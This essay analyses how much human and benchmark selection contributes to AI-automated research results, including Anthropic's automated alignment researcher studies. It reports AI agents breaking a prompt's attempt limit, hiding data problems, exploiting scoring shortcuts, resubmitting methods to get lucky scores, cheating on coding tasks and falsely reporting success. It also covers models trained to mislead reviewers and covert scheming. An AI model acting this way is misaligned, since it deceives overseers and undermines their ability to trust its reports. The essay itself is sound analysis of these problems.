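In computer science, that decision can often be automated with a benchmark. In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, Suwannik (2026) had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, try to improve algorithms from eleven published papers in fields ranging from image segmentation to bioinformatics. For each paper, the agent chose a measure and a dataset, reproduced the published result, and then tried up to 20 versions of its own. It was told to stop as soon as one beat the published result. It reported an improvement for all eleven papers, each within a working day.

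Some of the gains are too large to be luck, such as one algorithm that ran 193 times faster and another that ran more than 1,000 times faster. But stopping at the first success is risky for noisy measures such as accuracy. If each version has a 5% chance of beating the published score by luck, 20 independent versions have a 64% chance of producing at least one false improvement. A held-out test would catch most such false improvements. The agent also looked for a measure with clear room for improvement, and sometimes a gain on that measure came with a loss on another.

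The score of eleven out of eleven also depends on the agent breaking a rule in its prompt. In the experiment on machine learning with graphs, none of the first 20 versions beat the paper's result. The agent ignored the 20-version limit, continued to version 38, and succeeded by replacing the paper's method with a different one. If it had stopped at the limit, the score would have been ten out of eleven.

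Suwannik reported every experiment, so human selection among the eleven results was zero bits. Human judgement still affected what several of the results mean. In some experiments, Suwannik decided that Claude Code's dataset was too small to trust and switched to another. In others, Claude Code had used the wrong data files, or it was unclear whether Claude Code was comparing itself with the right baseline. It had presented plausible results without mentioning these problems. Suwannik calls critical judgement the core human contribution, which a count of bits does not measure.

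A newer Google system, ScientistTwo, also had a high success rate, and on a larger sample. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites it as improving on the published method in 86 of 107 problems from conference papers, which is 80%, or 0.3 bits. The problems came with programs that score each result, so a person didn't need to pick out the successes.

### More results than people can read

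Gusev and Bernal Neira gave coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI no score and no ideas, and told them to make useful progress in areas of optimisation and physical science. They ran the agents for several weeks on subscriptions that cost $800 a month. The agents produced enough material for 45 potential papers and wrote complete drafts of 22.

The researchers chose which topics the agents should write up, so they added about one bit of selection per draft. That may be too high, since they followed the agents' own recommendations and had to stop when they reached their subscription limits. They have found no major scientific error in what they have checked, but they estimate that a full review would take months. They have published all the output, including the notes that never became papers, but there is no acceptance rate because nobody has yet read enough of it to say what share is worth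 keeping.

They also asked the agents for experiments in catalysis, the use of materials to speed up chemical reactions. The agents considered more than 30 directions and ranked four laboratory programmes at the top, so they did at least 2.9 bits of selection without a person. A person can read the four proposals in an afternoon, but carrying them out requires a laboratory, and nobody had run any of the experiments by late September 2026.

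## How much did selection add in experiments on automated alignment research?

Testing a new way of training a small language model takes only a chip, an hour or two, and a benchmark to score the result, whereas a new catalyst has to be tested in a laboratory. Anthropic made use of this in two 2026 studies of automated alignment researchers (AARs), agents whose experiments aim to make models behave as people intend. In both studies, nearly all of the selection among the agents' finished methods was based on benchmark scores. People chose the problems, the benchmarks and, in the first study, the agents' starting directions.

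### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In the April study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, a small-scale version of a problem people may face when they supervise models more capable than themselves. A weak model labels training examples for a stronger one, with some mistakes, and the challenge is to train the stronger model to outperform the weak one. In the main task, the models judged which of two chat replies people had preferred.

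The score is the *performance gap recovered*. It is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 if the student does as well as one trained on the correct answers. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, a method that gets the student to 75% scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000, according to Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

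The comparison favours the agents. They could invent new methods, while the researchers were tuning old ones. They also had more time, since two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in only 112 hours. Neither advantage obviously explains such a large gap, but the agents could also use the score in ways that make 0.97 hard to take at face value.

### Unlimited scoring and lucky seeds

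The agents never saw the correct answers to the test questions, but they could submit predictions to a server for scoring as often as they liked. They used the scores to decide which methods to keep, so the questions were not a true held-out test set, although Wen and colleagues call them one because no agent trained on them. The team acknowledges the problem, writing that "essentially our test set is a validation set".

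Some of what the agents kept had scored well partly by luck. A number called the *seed* determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, so the same method can score slightly better or worse with a different seed. In the most extreme case, an agent trained a model with many seeds, kept the version with the best score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process.

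Agents also found several ways to score well without solving the intended problem. None of the researchers had predicted these, and Anthropic says that it detected and disqualified the entries. The team found that limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was as strict as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours. With any looser limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same methods.

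A rough calculation suggests that luck can't explain most of the result. Suppose each agent submitted once an hour, for 800 scores in total. Identifying the best one takes up to 9.6 bits of information, all supplied by the scoring server. If all 800 methods were equally good, the top score would exceed their true value by about 3.2 standard deviations of scoring noise. A true score of 0.23 could reach 0.97 this way only if the standard deviation were about 0.23, and with that much noise the researchers' own score would mean very little.

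However, the calculation assumes that each score is an independent draw. An agent that builds each generation on the previous one's top scorer, which may have won by luck, can overfit the test questions more than the calculation predicts, so testing on new data is a better check.

### Mathematics, code and a production model

The team took two of the agents' methods for chat replies and applied them to two other tasks, judging whether math solutions were correct and judging whether code was correct.

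| Method | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' best | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| The other | 0.75 | Worse than no method |

The best method clearly works on more than the questions it was selected on. Even on code, it scored double what people had achieved. The second method relied on knowledge the strong model had before training, and the model had much less knowledge of code than of mathematics.

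These scores also involve a little selection. People allowed themselves to adjust the methods' settings for the new tasks, but not to add or remove components. Wen and colleagues also describe the two methods as "representative", while Anthropic's announcement describes them as the two with the highest scores. If people picked them for another reason, such as being easy to transfer, the results are weaker evidence about the agents' other methods.

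The hardest test was on Claude Sonnet 4, with the systems Anthropic uses to train its products. The best configuration tried improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as a method that had scored 0.78, not the one that had scored 0.97. They suspect they didn't draw out the large model's knowledge well enough, since they tried only one simple way of doing so. That may be right, but the agents' methods also tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they had worked with. Methods that do this score higher when tested on those same models and data, however many times the agents can check their scores.

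### What people chose in April

No choice that people made among the agents' outputs came close to the 9.6 bits of selection from the scoring server, and people made their choices earlier. Anthropic says it deliberately picked a problem that was unusually well suited to automation because success had a single objective measure. The team picked two models with a large gap between them, both small enough to train in under two hours. It used chat replies for the search because the agents had found too many shortcuts in the mathematics and code tasks.

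People also gave each of the nine agents a different starting direction. One prompt recommended tools for looking inside the model, and another suggested giving some training examples more weight. The directions were deliberately vague, and each agent had to work out its own method.

In a second experiment, nine agents started without directions. They soon converged on a few similar ideas, mainly training the student on its own predictions, and reached a little under 0.7, almost triple the researchers' 0.23. Directions therefore seem to have added nearly 0.3, a large gain for what may have been a few minutes of typing. But the team ran only one group of nine under each condition, so some of the difference may be chance.

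More detailed help made things worse in earlier trials. When people prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, the agents stopped running small experiments to test an idea before committing to it. The team also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and agents that worked from it made much less progress. Most of the ideas fell into a few popular types, and many sounded principled but failed.

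### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 methods

In the second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, sharing a survey of earlier research, a forum and a leaderboard.

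In each round, an agent compared a few ideas and wrote a short paper on the one it chose. A second model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark questions. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it.

The score combines three to five benchmarks. For each one, the program measures what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed. It then takes the geometric mean of these fractions (for four benchmarks, the fourth root of their product), so a method scores zero overall if it leaves any benchmark unimproved. The program also disqualifies methods that clearly damage the model's general abilities.

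The number of methods the agents tried for each failure comes from an earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner.

| Failure | Methods | Gap closed by the winner | Bits to name the winner | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the real goal) | 44 | 96% | 5.5 | 5 |
| Deception | 163 | 82% | 7.3 | 6 |
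| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 151 | 79% | 7.2 | 3 |
| Jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests) | 152 | 67% | 7.2 | 7 |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | 7.4 | 4 |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | 7.7 | 0 |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | 7.3 | 1 |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | 7.6 | 0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | 7.6 | 0 |
| Sycophancy (giving in to the user's opinion) | 221 | 26% | 7.8 | 4 |

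These counts add up to 1,660, slightly more than the paper's total of 1,601, but the difference is too small to affect the bits.

A typical winning method was one of about 150, so identifying it takes at most 7.2 bits of information, all of which came from benchmarks. This doesn't count the choices agents made among their own ideas before training anything. If an agent picked the best of four ideas each time, that added up to two bits for every method on the leaderboard. The agents also built on methods that had already scored well, so the 150 methods were not independent attempts.

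### Taking the best of 150 noisy scores

Chen and colleagues point out that the winner's score is biased upwards because it is the highest of many noisy ones. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), which measures this bias in leaderboards of language models, traces the idea, known as the *winner's curse*, to auctions of oil leases. The company that most overestimates the oil in the ground tends to bid highest, so it wins the lease and then loses money.

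If all 150 methods were equally good, their scores would differ only because of scoring noise. The highest of 150 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score would be too high by an average of 2.65 standard deviations of that noise.

The study's benchmarks average about 200 questions, so a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. If the untrained model also starts at 50%, that error is about 7% of its gap to a perfect score, and averaging over four such benchmarks halves it to 3.5%. Choosing the winner by its score would then overstate the share of the gap it closed by about 9 percentage points. That could be a third of the result for sycophancy, where the winner closed 26% of the gap, but a small part of the 82% for deception.

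In reality the methods were not equally good, which makes the bias smaller. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × (standard deviation of the measured scores) × (expected maximum of n standard normal draws).

Here h² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between methods. The formula leaves out errors that all the methods share, for example because they answer the same questions. If the standard deviation is 20 points for the measured scores and 3.5 points for the noise, then h² is 0.97 and the winning score out of 150 is overstated by about 1.6 points. Luck therefore inflates the winning score much less when the methods are very different than when they are near-copies. Late in a run, when the agents are making small changes to the leading method, the overstatement is probably closer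 to the worst case.

Measurements elsewhere also suggest that the worst case is pessimistic. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) examined programs that search automatically for the best machine-learning model. It compared the highest test score among the candidates with the test score of the one that separate validation data would have picked. The gap grew with the number of candidates but reached only 0.27 percentage points, against a theoretical limit of 1.30. (The two numbers measure slightly different things, because the validation data had already picked a good candidate.)

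Some agents seemed to exploit noise in the scores. Chen and colleagues used a model to check the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating, and it confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Doing this ten times and keeping the best score would add about 1.5 standard deviations of noise without improving the method. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result.

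### What the held-out tests can answer

The study's main defence against luck was a further benchmark for each failure, which the agents never saw and could not query. This was sensible because AI systems tend to use test results when they have them. *The more you automate, the less you see* tested this by secretly reversing the test scores of candidate experiments, so that the candidate that did best on training and validation data appeared to do worst on the test. An AI scientist system chose that candidate 43.5% of the time, down from 78.5%. If the system had ignored the test scores, this rate should not have changed.

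In the August study, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. If the methods had no effect and each held-out score was equally likely to rise or fall, this would happen about once in 1,000 times, so the improvements were not just luck. But the held-out results don't show how much the leaderboard overstated the improvements. The held-out benchmarks use different questions and often a different format, so a smaller gain there could come from luck in the original score or from a harder test.

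For each failure, the team then picked whichever of the top three methods had the best held-out score. This choice accounts for up to 1.6 of the 7.2 bits of selection, and it meant that the held-out score was no longer a clean test of the chosen method. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a third evaluation, Petri, which nobody had used to choose the methods. In Petri, one model generates scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the target's responses from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The chosen methods beat the untrained model on almost every failure and conversation length. The improvements also held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

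Petri also provides something close to a replacement test of the leaderboard. For two failures, the team audited methods from the bottom, middle and top of the ranking. The ranking included only methods with a positive score that also passed the check on general abilities.

| Petri score (lower is safer) | Untrained model | Lowest-ranked method | 10th percentile | Median method | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
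| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Finding a method at least as good as the median takes one bit of selection, and finding the winner takes roughly six more. Those six bits contributed 0.4 points of the 6.6-point total gain in the audit score for prompt injection. For deception, they produced no improvement that the audit could detect. The leaderboard was still useful for avoiding bad methods, since the lowest-ranked method for deception was worse than no training.

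Four methods for each of two failures are too few to show that the returns flatten. The small models may have been about as safe as they could get, or the later gains may be real but too small for 100 audits to detect. Still, someone who saw only the 7.2 bits would greatly overestimate how much the last rounds of selection contributed.

### The benchmarks as a human choice

People chose the ten failures, partly because good benchmarks for them already existed. They read about 25 questions and 25 responses from each candidate benchmark before accepting it. For each failure, they also chose the target model with the most room to improve.

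The choice of benchmarks mattered a great deal. In one experiment, a group of agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark instead of three. The group's winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, 2.0% on one of the others and −11.9% on the third. Three more groups, each working on a different jailbreak benchmark, proposed 1,188 methods between them. None of their winning methods did noticeably better on average than the untrained model on benchmarks the method's group had not optimised for.

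Selecting these winners took at least as many bits as selecting those in the main study, and almost none of their value carried over. Choosing among 150 methods with a benchmark requires no human help, but people had to make sure the benchmark measured the right thing.

The tests for side effects show the same dependence. An automated selector will tend to accept side effects up to whatever limit people set. In two week-long runs on larger models, agents tried to fix ten failures at once, and a method failed if it made the model refuse harmless requests significantly more often. On the smaller of the two models, the best accepted method scored 21.6 and only just passed the refusal test, while one that refused too much scored 48.0. In the main experiments, all ten winners made their models somewhat worse at following detailed instructions, in five cases by around 10 to 12 percentage points,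 because the test of general abilities couldn't reliably detect smaller losses.

In the study's last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 proposed training data for an early version of a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The team measured this with Petri, which had also guided the search, rather than with an independent test, so the 65% may be somewhat too high.

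### Twenty-eight researchers with one attempt per idea

As a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the failures. The participants submitted 30 ideas for seven failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The team implemented each idea and trained the target model with three seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

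Anthropic illustrated this with deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. But the 85% is the average of the winners from several runs, while the 20% is the average of all six human ideas. Even if both groups had equally good ideas, the best of 150 would lie 2.65 standard deviations above the average human idea. The best of six would lie 1.27 above it, so comparing the agents' winners with the best human idea would remove almost half of the advantage that comes from selection.

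For deception, comparing the best agent method with the best human one removes most of the difference between agents and humans. Anthropic says the best agent method was 20% better. That method closed 82% of the gap in the main run, so the best human idea must have closed about 68%. The agents had a much larger lead on other failures, such as jailbreaks, where they closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea closed 10%.

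The researchers couldn't see a score and try again, which probably hurt them more than the small number of ideas. A plan that improves three benchmarks and leaves the fourth unchanged scores zero. An agent would learn this within an hour or two and fix the plan, but the researchers never found out. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero.

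Chen and colleagues agree that this isn't a direct comparison. They present it as evidence that agents can find promising methods for people to refine. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. At 150 methods in 48 hours, that is about 20 scored attempts, or more in runs that finished early. The result shows that 20 or more attempts with feedback beat a few without it. To find out whether the agents had better ideas, the team could have compared the human ideas with the agents' first proposals, or let the researchers revise their ideas after seeing the scores.

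The cost difference is a stronger argument for using agents. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips it used for training, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Even if a person with feedback could match an agent's results, few laboratories would pay people to make 150 attempts.

### Why human ideas did not help in August

The team also gave each of the 30 human ideas to a new group of agents as a starting point and compared these runs with 30 where the agents chose their own direction. The two sets of runs did about equally well. This seems to contradict the April study, where directions from people made a large difference.

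The April and August experiments gave agents different kinds of help, though. In April, each of the nine agents got its own vague direction, which kept them from all doing the same thing. In the main August comparison, all five agents in a group got the same detailed idea, which could not have made their work more varied. April's trials had already suggested that specific ideas are less useful than vague directions, though the specific ideas in those trials came from Claude.

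In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues tested whether variety in the starting ideas mattered. Seven groups gave each of their five agents a different human idea, seven gave all five the same idea, and seven gave them none. The groups with five ideas started with more varied methods, but this difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, all three kinds of group had settled on much the same approach. The agents could see each other's scores and code, so they had good reason to copy the leader. The groups without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but the difference was within the margin of error.

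The failures in August also had well-known remedies. Four agents surveyed the literature before each run, so even an "unguided" group started with a summary of what people had found to work. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods built on one technique from a 2023 paper. In a separate trial, agents without internet access closed 29.4% of the sycophancy gap with the survey and 20.7% without it. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs varied by more than this difference, so the trial is only weak evidence that the survey helped. Chen and colleagues say that their comparison "does not test whether human ideas help", because every group had read the same human research.

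A new idea adds little if the agents would soon have had it anyway. The best human idea for reducing deception was to train the model to answer the same way under pressure as it does to a plain question, using its own honest answers as the target. The agents' winning method used the same core idea and differed mainly in the details. An idea that the agents would propose in one out of four attempts adds only two bits, and they could make four attempts in about an hour.

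Improvements in the model may also have contributed, since the August agents used Opus 4.8 instead of 4.6. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. The April result is less certain than the August one because it compares one group with one group, while August compares 30 with 30. The August result is not enough to conclude that people have nothing useful to tell such agents, particularly about problems without an established literature.

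### Who chose the tasks in OpenAI's 46%?

The AAR studies followed agents through a few long searches, while OpenAI has measured success across its researchers' everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the agents' success rate in October 2026 at 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the success rate varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing at 75% of tasks that involved writing code for running finished models.

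If a researcher discards the failures, a success rate of 46% corresponds to 1.1 bits of selection per successful task. The figure is 0.3 bits for training-run checks and 2 bits for the difficult code. These are small compared with the 7.2 bits per winner in the August study, but they exclude any selection in the choice of task.

According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the 46% success rate is for tasks that researchers delegated. Suppose a researcher has 100 tasks of this length and gives an agent the 50 that look most suitable. If the agent completes 23 of them, its success rate is 46%. If it would have completed only seven of the other 50, its rate on all 100 would be 30%. Selection could also lower the measured rate, if people keep the quick and familiar tasks for themselves and delegate the ones they are stuck on.

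The rise since March is ambiguous in the same way. Agents have surely improved, but researchers have also had seven months to learn what to give them. The rise understates the agents' improvement if researchers have used that experience to delegate harder tasks, and overstates it if they have used it to avoid likely failures. Giving the October agents a sample of the tasks from March would separate the agents' improvement from the change in which tasks researchers choose.

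For its September report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI had a model judge whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the November figure also excludes such tasks, and they made up a fifth of all tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

The September report also found that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

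## What can human selection achieve when alignment work has no reliable score?

Anthropic's August study had benchmarks for every failure, so a program could choose among the agents' methods. Chen and colleagues considered this work comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark, "not a fallible human", decided whether a fix worked. Much of alignment research has no benchmark. Someone has to judge whether an argument for a model's safety is sound and decide which failures to look for, and often the only test is whether careful people are convinced. Selection by these people can still improve the work a great deal, unless the AI producing it gets better at convincing them without getting better at the research.

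### Which alignment work has no score

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Did a metric improve? | Making a model cheat on fewer tests |
| Normal science | Do experiments or mathematics support it? | Finding out whether training on insecure code makes a model misbehave elsewhere |
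| Conceptual research | By thinking and arguing about it | Deciding whether a safety argument covers the ways a model could fail |

The categories depend on how people can check the work, regardless of how original it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions.

Researchers can sometimes devise a numerical score for an alignment problem. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) lists several areas where this has worked, including weak-to-strong supervision, which Anthropic's April study scored by the performance gap recovered. Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, also says that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria, despite concentrating on them for much of the year.

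A new metric's scores also can't show whether it measures the right thing. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, counts working out how to measure alignment as conceptual research. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, says that people still have to decide which metrics are worth maximising, and that some questions are hard to turn into a metric, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Anthropic, in its announcement of the study by Chen and colleagues, calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

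### How honest agents could mislead people

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that automated research on such questions could be convincing and badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and they have in mind a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people decide whether the next is safe to deploy. The product of this research is an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, which here means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Their argument has five steps:

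1. The assessment depends on judgements that have no clear standard and that people get wrong in systematic ways.
2. The research will therefore contain mistakes that nobody notices, whether people or agents do it.
3. Agents' mistakes will be harder to notice than people's.
4. Further research can't be relied on to expose the mistakes in time, because the decisive test is to deploy the model.
5. Agents therefore have to make these judgements well the first time, and training them on human approval is not enough to achieve this.

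Bowkis and colleagues call the judgements in the first step "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". Deciding whether a photo shows a bus is fuzzy too, since nobody can write down the exact rule, but people are good at it. They are probably much worse at using a model's behaviour in tests to predict what it will do when it has real power.

The paper's abstract gives four reasons why agents' mistakes may be harder to catch. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, which removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Some solutions may depend on arguments that people can't follow. Agents that share weights, training data and training methods are also likely to make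 the same mistakes. The introduction adds that the volume of research makes it harder to see how the results depend on one another.

Shared mistakes can ruin an assessment even if each paper is right about its own uncertainty. Suppose the initial estimate is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, and ten papers each report a safe result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about one in 1,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, in which case a scheming model would have produced the same safe results. The chance of scheming is now about 9%, and 1,000 more papers that rely on the same assumption would leave it at about 9%.

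### A reviewer whom the generator learns to please

A single reviewer can select poorly even without these complications. Suppose a generator writes 100 arguments that a model is safe, five of them sound, and a reviewer passes 90% of the sound arguments and 10% of the unsound ones. Developers then train the generator on the reviewer's verdicts. It gets no better at writing sound arguments, but it learns what the reviewer likes, and 60% of its unsound arguments now pass.

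| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound arguments that pass | 4.5 of 5 | 4.5 of 5 |
| Unsound arguments that pass | 9.5 of 95 | 57 of 95 |
| Sound share of what passes | 32% | 7% |
| Evidence in a pass | 3.17 bits | 0.58 bits |
| Acceptance rate | 14% | 61.5% |
| Selection bits | 2.8 | 0.7 |

The evidence a pass provides depends on how much more often sound arguments pass than unsound ones. Before training, sound arguments pass nine times as often, so a pass provides log₂(9) = 3.17 bits of evidence and raises the odds that an argument is sound from 1:19 (5%) to 9:19 (32%). After training, they pass only 1.5 times as often, so a pass provides 0.58 bits and raises the odds to 1.5:19 (about 7%). Selection bits, by contrast, depend only on the acceptance rate.

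As with the model that judged proofs, producing more arguments leaves the sound share of what passes unchanged.

Human selection can make results worse when the reviewer chooses from many arguments and keeps only the most convincing one. Suppose that one argument in 1,000 is unsound but more convincing than any sound one, and that the reviewer ranks every sound argument above all the other unsound ones. With ten arguments to choose from, the reviewer picks a sound one only 40% of the time, mainly because the batch often contains none. With 100, the figure rises to 90%. It falls to 37% with 1,000, and to below 1% with 5,000, because a batch that large almost certainly includes at least one of the highly convincing unsound arguments.

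More candidates do help if the reviewer can apply a stricter standard that unsound arguments are less likely to meet than sound ones. If demanding better evidence meant passing 20% of the sound arguments and only 1% of the unsound ones, about half of what passed would be sound. The generator could make up for the lost sound arguments by writing 4.5 times as many arguments. But it may also have learned to write unsound arguments that meet the stricter standard. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), models trained on the verdicts of stricter model judges gave fewer wrong answers but also withheld right answers they could have given.

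More reviewers help if their mistakes are independent. If 5% of arguments are sound, and six independent reviewers each pass 90% of the sound ones and 60% of the unsound ones, 37% of the arguments that all six pass will be sound. If the six always agree, the figure is 7%, the same as with one reviewer.

A reviewer who knew that 60% of unsound arguments pass could also put less trust in arguments that pass. The research would then be mostly useless, which is much less dangerous than falsely believing a model is safe. But discounting the work correctly requires knowing how much unsound work passes, which nobody can measure if the mistakes go unnoticed.

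### How well the premises hold up

The example's numbers are invented, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports similar ones from an experiment. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people approve of, usually by rewarding outputs that a separate program predicts they will approve of. Reviewers had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a computer program it had written. Training hardly made the models more accurate, but the share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward program and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For computer programs, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

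Even if these reviewers had accepted 90% of correct answers, the evidence from a pass would have fallen from 1.13 to 0.47 bits in the first case. The reviewers also reported that they were misled by answers with invented or selectively chosen quotations, and by incorrect programs that passed all the tests the reviewers wrote.

However, the experiment is much weaker evidence than it first seems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe what they consider major bugs in the training. The stories were cut off so early that the model usually couldn't have known the answer, and the program that rewarded it never saw the story. A model trained this way can learn little except how to sound right. When they fixed these problems in one of the experiments, training made the model more accurate, but they did not repeat the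 tests with human reviewers. The original team replied that such cuts are common in practice, and that real reviewers often can't check a long source either.

It is therefore unclear whether ordinary training would raise a reviewer's rate of accepting wrong work from 10% to 60%. But even 10% may be too low, because these reviewers accepted between 30% and 47% of wrong answers before the disputed training. The study measured this only on questions that the models got wrong both before and after that training. Reviewers with days instead of minutes would surely do better, at least on questions where the answer is in the text.

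The evidence on models as judges depends less on one experiment. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) cites a case in which a judge passed a growing share of answers during training while true accuracy stayed flat. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that mistakes that fool one judge can also fool judges from other model families.

Some evidence also supports the premise that people judge alignment research badly. The experienced researchers in *TASTE* often disagreed at first about which of two safety proposals was better. Their judgements are therefore noisy, but noise is a smaller problem than a shared bias because it averages out over many reviewers. Many of the reviewers in Si's study assumed that a proposed method would work, which is closer to the systematic error that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Those proposals were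 about prompting, though, and an experiment could show that the reviewers were wrong.

Agents go wrong in ways that people don't expect, as with the scoring shortcuts in Anthropic's April study. Bowkis and colleagues also cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases. People caught all of these, so they are evidence that agents make mistakes, but not that the mistakes are hard to catch. An undetected mistake would be better evidence, but nobody can cite one before it is detected.

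There is good evidence that models share mistakes. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, when one model judge rejected a correct answer, most of the other judges also rejected it in 61% to 88% of cases, compared with 16% to 36% when the first judge accepted the answer. But human scientists share mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues themselves give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Their argument requires agents to be more alike than human researchers are. That seems likely for copies of one model, but the figures above include no comparison with humans.

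The claim about arguments that people can't follow is mostly a prediction. Mathematics already has one such argument, the Riemann proof, which a checker verified although no reader could. A safety argument of that length would have no such checker, because its weak point would probably be an assumption about the world rather than a step in the logic.

Mistakes matter less if later experience corrects them, as it did with the aether. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, explains why alignment may be different. A developer training an AI to make money could test it with a pretend trading account, then a real one, and then a whole company. Each test is more informative and riskier than the last, but a failure costs only money. The most informative test of whether a superintelligence is aligned is to deploy it, and a failure could be catastrophic.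 Safer tests exist, but people have to judge how much they reveal about how the AI would behave once deployed.

How serious this is depends on whether lessons from today's models carry over to the next ones. The methods from Anthropic's August study carried over to larger models, but the April method did not carry over to a production model. Neither result is much evidence about models that are better than people at alignment research.

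### Why checking might still work

In a 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leike gave the simplest argument for optimism, which is that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, "including alignment research". This is plainly true of many proofs, which a reader can check in a day though they took years to find. Confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out in a safety argument is also easier than finding it. It is less obvious that evaluation is easier when a reviewer must judge whether an argument has any flaws, because the reviewer may need to think of something its author missed.

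Carlsmith's version needs only some alignment research to be easy to check. He argues that much of it is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, and that it is unusually convenient because researchers can look inside a model and repeat an experiment at computer speed. Agents could do this research first, and people could use the results to get better at evaluating the rest.

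Researchers could measure how well assisted reviewers do. For example, they could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether those people catch the mistakes with help from AI. They could also keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can reproduce the results with the model's help. Experiments like these would replace the invented 10% and 60% with measured rates.

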